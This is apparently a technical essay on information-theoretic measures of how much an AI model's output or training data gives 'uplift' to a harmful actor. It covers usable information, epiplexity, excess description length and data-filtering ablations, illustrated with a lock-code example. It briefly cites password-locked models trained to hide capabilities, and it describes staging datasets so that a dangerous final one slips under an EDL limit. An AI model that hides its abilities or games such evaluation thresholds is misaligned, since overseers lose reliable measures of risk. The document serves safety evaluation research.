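To use a gain function for hazardous uplift, an evaluator would have to list the actions open to the actor, including doing nothing, and the states of the world that determine whether each action works. The evaluator would also have to specify the probabilities the actor initially assigns to those states. These beliefs may be mistaken, and Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a version of min-entropy leakage for attackers whose prior information is inaccurate, misleading or outdated. Finally, the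 evaluator would have to assign a value to each combination of action and state.

It is worth different things to different people, so one table isn't enough. What the actor gains determines what he will do, while the harm to everyone else determines how much it matters. Suppose a burglar was going to smash a $2,000 door to steal a $500 television. If a chatbot gives him the code, he gains, because smashing a door is slow and noisy, and the damage falls by $2,000. If the chatbot gives the code to someone who would otherwise have stayed at home, it adds $500 of harm. The increase in expected harm is therefore

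Σ p(x, y) h(a(y), x) − Σ p(x) h(a₀, x)

where h is the harm table, a(y) is what the actor does after seeing output y, and a₀ is what he would have done without it. The actor's own gains enter only through his choice of a(y) and a₀.

Small problems of this kind are manageable. Washburn describes a study of air operations in which planners could choose among plans for good, marginal or bad weather. The best policy scored 139.7 on the study's scale with a forecast and 119.4 without one, so the forecast was worth 20.3. The analysts needed values for 18 combinations of forecast, plan and weather, and would have needed 27 without a simplifying assumption. The number of combinations multiplies with every new source of uncertainty. With 20 possible actions, 50 relevant states of the world and 100 distinguishable replies, an actor would face 100,000 combinations.

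No single organization could fill in the tables. A developer knows what its model outputs, specialists in the field can judge whether an approach would work, and police and intelligence agencies know most about who might try and with what means. How many dollars count as equal to a death is a political decision, and developers already make decisions of that sort when they set their thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, amounts to a harm table with two values, severe and not severe. Risk models estimate how likely those outcomes are.

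Many entries would be guesses, and Washburn is wary of models that rely on numbers nobody can measure. Analysts tend to adjust such numbers until the results match what experts expected, so it is hard to learn anything from the model, and people can easily manipulate it for political purposes. He concedes that there is often no alternative yet.

One could instead assume the worst case, which requires no tables. If a reply can take only 32 forms, a burglar who never receives it could pick one at random and act on it, with a 1 in 32 chance of picking the right one. So the reply can multiply his expected gain by at most 32, whatever his goal, provided that no outcome counts as less than zero. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions (2022)* develops a family of "maximal" leakage measures that are also based on how many times larger the adversary's expected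 gain can become. Such a limit is useful for a system that can answer only "yes" or "no", but a 6,000-character reply can take so many forms that the limit is too high to rule anything out.

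## What a receiver with limited skill can use

A gain function assumes an ideal actor, who draws every conclusion his information allows. A theorem of information theory shows that a model trained only on public text can't tell such an actor anything new if he has all of that text and unlimited time to think about it. People often object to worrying about uplift at all because they think such a model can't tell anybody anything new, but the theorem supports that objection only under these conditions.

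### The data processing inequality

Let W be a fact about the world, such as a lock code. X is the public text that a model learned from, and Y is the model's reply. If the reply depends on the world only through the text, the data processing inequality states that

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what the text and the reply together reveal about W:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

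The term I(W;Y|X) is the information about the world W that the reply Y adds for someone who already has the text X. It is zero because the reply depends on the world only through the text. That leaves I(W;X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y), and since I(W;X|Y) can't be negative, I(W;Y) can't exceed I(W;X). This holds even if the model chooses its words randomly, because that randomness is independent of W.

The condition can fail if a model also learns from private documents or from answers its developer paid specialists to write, or if it uses tools to look things up or run tests after training. The theorem then no longer limits the reply to what was in the public text.

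But even when the condition holds, a reply that adds zero bits can save a lot of work. Suppose the code of the ten-switch lock appears on one page of a public library with a million pages. A burglar who reads one page a minute, eight hours a day, needs almost three years on average to find it. A chatbot trained on the library gives him the code in seconds.

Translation and explanation help in the same way. The page may be in a language the burglar can't read, or it may give the code as 17 × 19 in binary when he can't multiply. Correcting errors also helps. Suppose three forum posts each give the code, but every switch in every post has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A burglar who trusts one post opens the door 35% of the time. If a chatbot takes the majority position for each switch, its answer is right 75% of the time, although it can't contain more information about the code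 than the three posts together.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, learned without any human games, from a short set of rules and a short training algorithm. By Shannon's measure it gained almost no information, because the rules and the algorithm already determine the result. Yet it plays better than any human, and its weights take up megabytes.

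### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, keep Shannon's subtraction but restrict who does the predicting. In their notation, X is the message and Y is what the receiver wants to know. A predictor f is a rule that turns a message into probabilities for Y, and V is the set of predictors that the receiver is able to use. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprisal that any of these predictors can achieve:

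H_V(Y|X) = the smallest value of E[−log₂ f[x](y)] over all f in V

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the message is empty. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. The only condition on V is that the receiver can ignore the message, so usable information is never negative.

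Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Suppose the lock's owner sends the code to a friend in an RSA message, and a burglar intercepts it. With unlimited computing power he could work out the code from the message and the public key, so the mutual information is 10 bits. With the computing power he has, he can do no better than give each code a probability of 1/1,024. H_V(Y|X) is therefore still 10 bits, and the usable information is zero. Once somebody decrypts the message, it rises to 10 bits. (This assumes that the owner's software mixes random data into the message, as real systems do. Otherwise the burglar could encrypt all 1,024 codes himself and see which result matched.)

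So the data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Computation can increase usable information, as it does when a model translates or explains something.

Usable information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information, which is the same both ways. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from their product may take impractically long. The primes therefore provide plenty of usable information about the product, but the product provides almost none about the primes.

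To estimate usable information, an evaluator needs many examples of messages paired with correct answers. He trains one model to predict the answer from the message and another to predict it from an empty message. The estimate is the second model's average surprisal on held-out examples minus the first's. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of this estimate. The bound typically halves when the number of examples quadruples, and it is tighter for simpler sets of predictors. Mutual information is much harder to estimate for data as complex as text. One popular estimator's result can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of its batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024 examples.

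### A locksmith and a novice

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend the measure to single messages. Let g be the best predictor in V without a message and g′ the best predictor with one. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of message x about the correct answer y is

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

This has the same form as the pointwise mutual information that Glukhov and colleagues used, except that both probabilities come from predictors the receiver could use.

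Suppose a locksmith and a novice each receive two texts about the ten-switch lock. One is a public wiring diagram, which reveals all ten switches to anyone who can read it. The other is a chatbot's plain-English summary of the diagram, which gives only the first eight switches. The novice can't read wiring diagrams.

| | Shannon information (bits) | Usable by the locksmith (bits) | Usable by the novice (bits) |
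|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Summary | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Summary, for someone who already has the diagram | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The summary raises the novice's chance of opening the door in one try from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 4, even though it contains less information than the diagram he already had. The objection is therefore wrong about him, though it is right about the locksmith, who could open the door with the diagram alone.

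The last row uses a conditional version of the measure, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 and Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, apply to training datasets. If B is what the receiver already has, the message adds

I_V(X→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,X)

B can hold the whole baseline, such as a set of search results, as in the Shannon version in the first section. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023) describes REV, a measure that applies the same idea to explanations. It counts only the relevant information that an explanation adds to what the input or the answer already contains.

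The PVI of a single diagram can be negative, although the average across diagrams can't. Suppose the novice has learned to read some diagrams but misreads an unusual one. If the probability he gives the right code falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 16,384, that diagram's PVI is −4 bits. The average stays at or above zero because the best predictor, like Washburn's ideal decision-maker, ignores messages that do more harm than good overall.

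Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the measure with small language models on standard datasets. In one, the model has to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. The lowest score they list is −4.6 bits, for "Wash you!", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical. After reading it, the model gave the correct label about 1/25 of the probability it would have given without reading anything. Some other sentences with very low scores turned out to be mislabeled.

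Correlations between different models' scores were above 0.80 on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar dataset. An evaluator who uses a model to stand in for an actor could therefore get quite different scores for the same text by choosing a different model.

People and machines can differ even more. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how much a listing's text reveals about whether an AI agent would select the product. Listings written after the release of ChatGPT contained 0.143 bits more of this information that a language model could use, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, the information that people could use changed little or not at all. A language model is therefore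 a doubtful substitute for a human reader, and measuring what people could use required an experiment with people.

### Logical depth

The library example suggests measuring help by the work it saves. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed this in 1988, arguing that a message is valuable because somebody has already done work that the receiver would otherwise have to do.

He called the measure logical depth. As Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe*, it is the plausible number of computing steps in an object's history. Imagine a computer that runs random programs. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints the string x and stops, and let P_t(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. The string is "t deep with b bits confidence" if

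P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b)

With b = 10, the fast programs account for less than 1/1,024 of the probability of getting x, so almost every plausible way of producing the string takes longer than t.

A random string is shallow because a program that contains the string and prints it is fast, and no other program for it is much shorter. A million zeros are shallow too, since a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of π look random, but a short, slow program produces them, so they may be deep, though nobody has proved it. Age doesn't make something deep. Bennett mentions old rocks, whose long history a computer might simulate quickly because so little happened.

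Depth thus avoids the mistake of the compression measures discussed earlier, which ranked random characters above everything else. It also explains how a message can be valuable even when the receiver could, in principle, have worked it out. But it isn't a practical measure of uplift.

Nobody can calculate depth, because P(x) depends on which programs eventually stop, which is the halting problem again. The definition also uses one standard computer for all receivers, so a text has the same depth for the locksmith and the novice. Finally, depth describes only the string, not what it is for. Suppose a public rule says that the lock code is ten particular binary digits of π, a very long way into the sequence. Calculating them might take weeks, but the ten digits are shallow, because a program that just prints them is about as short as any other. To measure how much work the chatbot saved, an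 evaluator must count the steps from the public rule, which is the burglar's starting point.

Combining messages is a problem for depth too. Bennett notes that mixing a deep string with random digits, as in the example of the lock code split across two slips of paper, produces two strings that are almost certainly shallow separately but deep together.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues set out instead to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. They split the information in the data into structure, which they call epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and unpredictable noise.

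Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Each program P has a length in bits, |P|, and leaves an average surprisal of E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. Let P* be the program for which the sum of the two is smallest. Then

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity and H_T is the time-bounded entropy. The program contains the patterns worth learning, and the surprisal covers what the program can't predict.

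Suppose a spreadsheet lists the addresses of 1,000 houses and the ten-bit code of each front door. If the codes are random, no program can predict them from the addresses, so the codes have 10,000 bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. Suppose instead that the builder calculated each code from the address, using a rule that takes 500 bits to write down. For a learner with enough time to run the rule, the codes have about 500 bits of epiplexity and no entropy. If the rule is too slow for the learner to run and there is no shortcut, the codes look random to that learner and have 10,000 bits of entropy again.

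Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random digits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed. For a learner with limited time, the entropy is nearly the full length of the output, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, because nobody can search through all programs. The simpler of their two methods records the surprisal of each piece of data just before the model trains on it, subtracts the final model's surprisal on the same piece, and adds up the differences. The total is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.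 The researchers say this method is not rigorous.

The stricter method trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model, and counts the bits needed to correct the student's predictions at each step. It usually takes two to ten times as long as the simple method. The simple method typically gives values several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly.

One experiment trained language models to predict cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict what it would look like after 48 steps. They quickly learned the simple patterns that rule 15 produces. Under rule 30 the result looked random, and they learned nothing. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity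 was high. All three rules are about equally short, so the length of a rule doesn't determine how much there is to learn from the data it produces.

The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, listing either the moves or the final position first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and with enough computing power this order produced higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead.

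In a comparison of different kinds of data, web text had the highest epiplexity, chess games came second and small images came last. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

Models with more computing power usually learn more structure, but not always. In another experiment with rule 54, models that could work through the intermediate steps did worse than the others until they had enough computing power. They then improved suddenly and their epiplexity dropped, probably because they had replaced a large collection of approximations with the short rule. So a better model may learn fewer bits from the same data and still predict it more accurately.

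Epiplexity is limited as a measure of hazard because, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, it measures the amount of structure regardless of its content. A database of chess games could easily score higher than a manual on picking locks. In the example of the 1,000 houses, a list of random codes would open every door and have almost no epiplexity. The measure is better suited to data that teaches a general method, such as the builder's rule, which would also work on houses that aren't on the list.

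### Predictors and people

Usable information largely answers the objection about public text. It explains why a reply can help someone who already has the text, and it gives a procedure for measuring how much. The result could still be close to zero for an actor who can find and follow a good textbook, but that would be a finding about a particular actor, which the theorem alone could not establish.

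None of the experiments above measured hazardous uplift. Those closest to harmful content concern offensive language. Zhang and colleagues examined a dataset of tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The tweets contained 0.649 bits of usable information about the labels, and a list of offensive words alone provided 0.563 bits. They also examined pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic in which people had chosen the less harmful reply. Swear words helped to predict the choice but were not enough by themselves. These results show how easily a model can recognize what people label as harmful, not how much a reply would help someone to do harm.

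Applying the measure to uplift would require choosing V, the set of predictors available to the receiver, and the choice could decide the result. A reply based on public text adds nothing if V contains every predictor, while almost any clear explanation adds a lot if V contains only very weak ones. Anthropic's thresholds refer to people with an undergraduate science degree, but nobody knows which V corresponds to such a person.

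Training also gives the predictors an advantage that real actors lack, because the evaluator shows them many messages together with the correct answers. A burglar has no collection of solved locks to practise on. Finzi and colleagues make the related criticism that V limits how long a predictor may run but not how long it takes to find a good one. Their own time limit covers both.

V is also fixed, so it doesn't account for learning. Suppose a chatbot teaches the novice to read wiring diagrams without mentioning any particular lock. The lesson contains no information about the ten-switch lock's code, so it scores zero on its own. But after the lesson, he can get all 10 bits from the lock's public diagram, and he can work out other locks' codes from their diagrams too. To capture this effect, an evaluator would have to score the lesson together with everything the novice might read later.

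Finally, a predictor only has to assign probabilities. If it assigns 0.99 to the correct next step of a task, it has gained nearly all the available bits. A person still has to carry out that step, which takes the right equipment and often practical skill that nobody has written down.

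## Counting the bits a model absorbs from training data

When a developer trains a language model on a dataset, the model is the receiver, and the developer can read its probabilities before and after every training step. This removes one difficulty of measuring information for a human receiver, since nobody knows what probability a burglar gives to each lock code.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to count the bits of generalizable structure that a model absorbs from a dataset. They study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. They want to distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, which gives it a new one. Testing the model before fine-tuning can't distinguish the two, because a model that has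 an ability but doesn't show it gets the same score as a model without it. The difference matters for misuse because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

### Sending labels instead of a model

The measure comes from a thought experiment. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Both have the original model, and they have agreed on every detail of the training procedure. Alice also has the dataset, which pairs each input with a label, such as an address with its front door code. Bob has the inputs but not the labels.

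Alice could send the finished model, but a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each comes to 128 billion bits. She can instead send the labels and let Bob repeat the training:

1. Alice encodes the first label using the probabilities that the current model gives to all possible labels. With arithmetic coding, this takes about as many bits as the label's surprisal.
2. Bob decodes the label with his copy of the model.
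3. Both train their copies on that label in the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They do the same for every remaining label, each time using the newly updated model.

The labels become cheaper to send as the model gets better at predicting them. If ℓᵢ is the surprisal of label i just before the model trains on it, the total cost of n labels is

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

MDL stands for minimum description length, and this sequential way of calculating it is called prequential coding.

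The total includes noise that no amount of training would make predictable. To remove it, let L_test be the final model's average surprisal on new examples from the same source. Sending n new labels with the final model would cost n × L_test bits, and subtracting this gives the excess description length:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test

Suppose four labels take 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 bits to encode, and a new label takes 0.5 bits on average with the final model. The MDL is 6.5 bits. Four new labels would take 2 bits on average, so the EDL is the difference, 4.5 bits.

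Developers often train on the same data several times. Alice doesn't need to send anything for the later passes, so the MDL includes only the first one. Later passes can still raise the EDL by reducing the test loss. If they reduced it to 0.25 bits in this example, the EDL would rise to 5.5 bits.

The calculation resembles the simpler method of estimating epiplexity, but it measures the final loss on new examples, so it does not count labels that the model has only memorized. It needs only a training log and a test set, which makes it far more practical than Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach, which is usually unknown.

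The result for a single dataset is an estimate, because it depends on which examples the dataset contains and on their order. The relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the uncertainty, especially for small datasets, and the most striking claims about elicitation concern very small ones.

### Fast and slow learning

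EDL is not the amount by which the model improved. In the example, the loss fell from 3 bits to 0.5, an improvement of 2.5 bits per label, but the EDL was 4.5 bits. Writing the formula another way shows why:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L_test) + (ℓ₂ − L_test) + … + (ℓₙ − L_test)

Each term is the model's loss at that point minus its final loss, so a model that takes a long time to improve accumulates more bits. Suppose two models train on 1,000 labels, and both go from a loss of 3 bits to 0.5. One reaches 0.5 after a single label and has an EDL of 2.5 bits. The other improves steadily over the whole dataset and has an EDL of about 1,250 bits, so it absorbs about 500 times as many bits as the first.

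EDL could distinguish elicitation from teaching by how many bits a model must absorb to improve a lot. A few bits suggest that the model nearly had the ability already, while many bits suggest that it had to build the ability from the data.

A model can also learn slowly because of its training procedure. Suppose the developer in the first example uses a lower learning rate, which means that the model changes less after each label. The losses on the four labels are now 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bits, or 9 bits in total. If later passes bring the test loss down to 0.5 bits as before, the EDL is 7 bits instead of 4.5, although the model is no better. Donoway and colleagues call this dependence on the training procedure a feature, because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they recommend holding the procedure fixed in any comparison. EDL is therefore a property of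 the dataset, the starting model and the training procedure together.

EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse at predicting new data. Training for too long on a small dataset can make the model worse at the task, and the EDL may then be negative.

### A town with a hundred streets

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show what EDL counts. In the simplest one, the labels are random, like the 1,000 door codes that had almost no epiplexity. Sending the codes takes 10,000 bits, and the trained model still needs 10 bits for the code of a house it hasn't seen, so the EDL is 10,000 − 1,000 × 10 = 0. The EDL is zero even if the model has memorized all 1,000 codes and could give them to a burglar.

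Other measures count memorized facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the 1,000 codes would fit in 5,000 parameters. An evaluator worried about specific secrets would need such a measure.

Another toy model has a learner who must collect many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose a town has 100 streets, and all the houses on a street share a random ten-bit code. A model that trains on one house learns the code for the whole street. The table shows the average EDL when the training examples are houses chosen at random. It also shows the EDL for a second model, which already knows the codes for this town and for one other town, and gives each town an even chance of being the right one. (The two towns have different codes on every street.)

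| Houses in the training data | EDL, codes new to the model (bits) | Per house | EDL, codes already known (bits) | Per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 268 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 179 | 538 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.001 |

When the codes are new to the model, the EDL per house rises until the dataset has about 179 houses. By then the dataset covers roughly 83 of the streets, and most further houses are on streets already covered. When the model has already learned the codes, the first house identifies the town, and the EDL per house only falls. Donoway and colleagues propose using the rise to identify teaching and the steady fall to identify elicitation.

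A low EDL from a small dataset doesn't show that the model learned little. In the first row, after training on 10 houses, the first model has learned nearly ten street codes, which is almost 100 bits' worth, and could open about one door in ten. Yet its EDL is only 5 bits, because encoding a new house's code with the model still takes about 9 bits on average, and the formula subtracts that amount once for each of the 10 training houses.

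Format can also disguise the pattern, because a model often has to learn how to present its answers as well as the answers themselves. Suppose it must put each code in a set phrase, which adds 30 bits the first time and none after that. If the codes are new to the model, the EDL per house starts at about 30 bits, falls to 2.3 bits for a dataset of 30 houses, and then rises to a peak of about 3.2 bits. An evaluator who stopped at 30 houses would see the falling pattern of elicitation, even though the model is learning codes it never knew. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

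### Rare cases

A rule that saves Δ bits on a proportion π of cases saves π × Δ bits per case on average. If one building in 1,000 is a bank vault, a rule that saves 10 bits on every vault code saves only 0.01 bits per building. Like other averages, EDL therefore gives little weight to rare but grave cases.

The choice of test examples can change the EDL enormously. Suppose a model trains on the codes of 1,000 vaults. The first 100 codes take 10 bits each to encode, after which the model has learned the rule and the other 900 take none, so the MDL is 1,000 bits. The final model can open every vault in the country, so it needs no bits for new vaults, and the EDL measured on them is 1,000 bits. On a random mixture of buildings, it needs 9.99 bits on average, because it has learned nothing about ordinary houses. Subtracting 1,000 × 9.99 from the MDL gives an EDL of −8,990 bits for the same model.

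Strictly, the definition rules out the second calculation because it requires the test examples to come from the same source as the training examples. But real datasets are mixtures, and a test set that matches the mixture will contain few vaults. The evaluator can fix this by testing on vaults separately, but only if they know in advance which part of the data is dangerous.

### Whether one label can supply many bits

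Donoway and colleagues say that a yes/no label can give a learner more than one bit, and that it is a common mistake to think otherwise. They imagine a learner who considers m rules equally likely and then sees an example that fits only one of them. The learner's uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ m bits to zero, however few possible labels there are.

This can happen with an individual label, but not on average. A burglar who considers 1,024 codes equally likely might ask whether the code is 1101000110.

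| Answer | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Codes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| No | 1,023/1,024 | 0.0014 | 1,023 |
| Average | | 0.011 | |

An unlikely "yes" does supply 10 bits, but the question yields only about 0.011 bits on average. The burglar would do better to ask whether the first switch is up, which yields one bit either way. No yes/no question can yield more than one bit on average.

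The paper's formal proposition requires that only one rule fit the label the learner saw. It also requires that every possible label fit the same number of rules. Together, these conditions exclude the case the proposition is supposed to explain. They imply that each label fits exactly one rule, so there must be as many labels as rules. With 1,024 rules, there would be 1,024 possible labels, so it is unsurprising that one label supplies 10 bits. If the only labels were "yes" and "no", there could be only two rules, and the label would supply one bit.

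According to the same proposition, without the second condition one example can add at most log₂ of the number of labels or the number of rules, whichever is smaller. This limit also holds only on average, since the burglar's lucky "yes" adds 10 bits with only two possible labels. The paper is wrong that the label and the rule can have large mutual information when the label's entropy is small, because mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable.

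The argument about elicitation doesn't depend on any of this. Elicitation can take few bits because little is left to decide. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" could all be correct replies. If the three kinds of reply are equally likely, showing the model which one the user wants takes about 1.6 bits. The model can then do thousands of other sums, because it could already add.

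### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests these ideas on real models, using tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. Its main finding is that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacks, to a comparable level, takes orders of magnitude more information.

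Donoway and colleagues used models from the Llama 3 family (1 to 8 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (1.5 to 14 billion), as well as TinyStories-1B. In elicitation, the EDL per token (a word or piece of a word) fell steadily as the dataset grew. In teaching, it rose at first, as in the example of the town with a hundred streets. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the EDL fell to nearly zero.

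The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew beforehand. The researchers first taught the model a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with the usual operator sign. The task then showed the pattern of elicitation rather than teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Comparing different tasks gives weaker evidence because they might differ in many other ways.

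The experiments also tested how much a small set of parameters can absorb. Methods such as LoRA save computing power by training only a small number of parameters added to the model. These methods fell clearly behind full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, or about 1 bit in teaching. With a million trainable parameters, the limits would be about 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for these thresholds is still an open question.

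*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, instead restricts how much of the model can change. The researchers trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held across model sizes and families, including reasoning models.

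A parameter stored in 32 bits can't hold more than 32 bits of information, so 100 of them hold at most 3,200 bits, as much as 400 characters of plain text. It would be hard to fit a difficult new skill in so little space, so these results suggest that most of the ability was already in the model. Unlike EDL, this argument doesn't depend on the learning rate or the order of the examples. But closing 50% of the gap was the best result, not the typical one, and it doesn't mean much if the gap is small or mostly a matter of format.

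With an ordinary model, researchers can only infer that an ability was latent. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training models to hide abilities they were known to have, and found that a few demonstrations were often enough to restore those abilities.

The models in these EDL experiments are small by current standards, and the tasks are harmless. No one knows whether a dangerous ability in a much larger model would show equally clear patterns.

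### Why a small count is not reassuring

If a model's performance rises sharply while it absorbs only a few bits from a dataset, it probably had the ability already, and anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to bring that ability out. According to *The Elicitation Game* (2025), people have found latent abilities in models long after their release. A low EDL in this case is a warning about the model, even if the dataset contains nothing secret. A developer might miss this warning by assuming that a dataset is harmless if the model learned little from it.

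In such a case, the dataset's uplift depends on the baseline. The dataset may add a great deal to what the model does when a user simply asks, but nothing to the best that a skilled person could already get out of the model. EDL doesn't determine which comparison is right, but it can show that the two are likely to differ.

A low EDL without any improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may already have been good at the task, the data may contain nothing to learn, or the training may have gone badly. In the last case, a developer with a better training procedure might still bring out the ability.

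A high EDL is only weak evidence of safety. It shows that one procedure absorbed many bits from one dataset, but a better procedure or a more carefully chosen dataset might achieve the same performance with fewer. Minimum Conversational Complexity has the same asymmetry.

EDL also excludes information in the inputs, because Bob has them from the start. If the inputs are the addresses of houses whose owners are away and the labels are the colours of the front doors, EDL counts only what the model learns about the colours. Scoring the inputs as well would count the addresses, but most of the extra bits might come from harmless text.

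Donoway and colleagues state that EDL does not measure semantic information. A high value shows that a model predicts labels better, whether it understands the subject or has found a superficial pattern. Like epiplexity, EDL does not measure whether the subject is dangerous. Donoway and colleagues also limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, where every example has a correct label, and say that reinforcement learning and training on people's preferences need further work.

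The multiplication experiment shows a problem with scoring datasets one at a time. Once a model has learned to multiply, it needs far less information to learn a task that depends on multiplication. If a dangerous ability requires several skills, a developer could teach the harmless ones first, and the dataset that completes the ability would then have a low EDL. That last dataset could pass a rule that rejects any dataset with an EDL above a fixed limit, even though the model could not do the dangerous task without it.

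## Testing a dataset's contribution by removing it

Excess description length measures how many bits a model absorbs from a dataset, but it doesn't show what the model would lack without that dataset. The direct way to find out is to train the model without it. Some developers already remove data for safety reasons through pretraining data filtering, in which they take material on dangerous subjects out of the text a model first learns from and train on the rest. If they also train a second model on all the text, they can compare the two to estimate what the removed material contributed.

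### Training the same model twice

The two models should have the same design, settings and amount of training text. If the filtered model is trained on less text, it might do worse for that reason alone. *Deep Ignorance* made up the difference by training its filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

The developer then compares the models' losses on held-out text, which resembles the removed material but which neither model has seen:

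ΔL = L(without the data) − L(with the data)

Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A model with a loss of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Papers that give the loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, use e instead of 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The developer also gives both models capability tests, such as exam questions on the removed subject, and checks that their scores on other subjects still match.

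The filtered model is the baseline in this comparison, and it still has all the other data. If a fact also appears in a hundred texts that the developer kept, the measured contribution of one removed text that contains it is close to zero.

Loss and test scores usually change together when the removed data affects most of the held-out text and the test covers the same material. One can change without the other when only a few words matter, or when the test is too hard or too easy to show the change.

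### A hundred tokens in a million

Suppose a developer removes a collection of locksmiths' notes. The held-out text is a million tokens of other notes about the same doors, and 100 of those tokens are door codes. Each door has one of 32 equally likely codes, and each code is a single token. The model that trained on the notes knows all the codes, so predicting them costs it almost nothing. The filtered model has to guess, which costs log₂ 32 = 5 bits per code. If the two models predict the other 999,900 tokens equally well, the average loss rises by

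100 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005 bits per token

Filtering would raise a perplexity of 8 to 8.003. Yet the unfiltered model can open all 100 doors on the first try, while the filtered model can open about three.

Averaging can also exaggerate a contribution. The first model may have learned from the notes how locksmiths write, including their abbreviations and part numbers. If unfamiliarity with this style adds 0.01 bits to the filtered model's loss on every token, its average loss rises 20 times as much as it did from losing the codes, even though knowing the style wouldn't help a burglar.

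Scoring only the 100 codes, or asking the model for each one, would avoid the dilution. But both methods require the evaluator to know in advance which details matter, as with the bank vaults in the previous section.

### Removing medicine and biology from language models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents. Their held-out text was medical research articles with unrelated tokens deleted. Deleting those tokens reduces the dilution, though a medical token isn't necessarily a decisive one.

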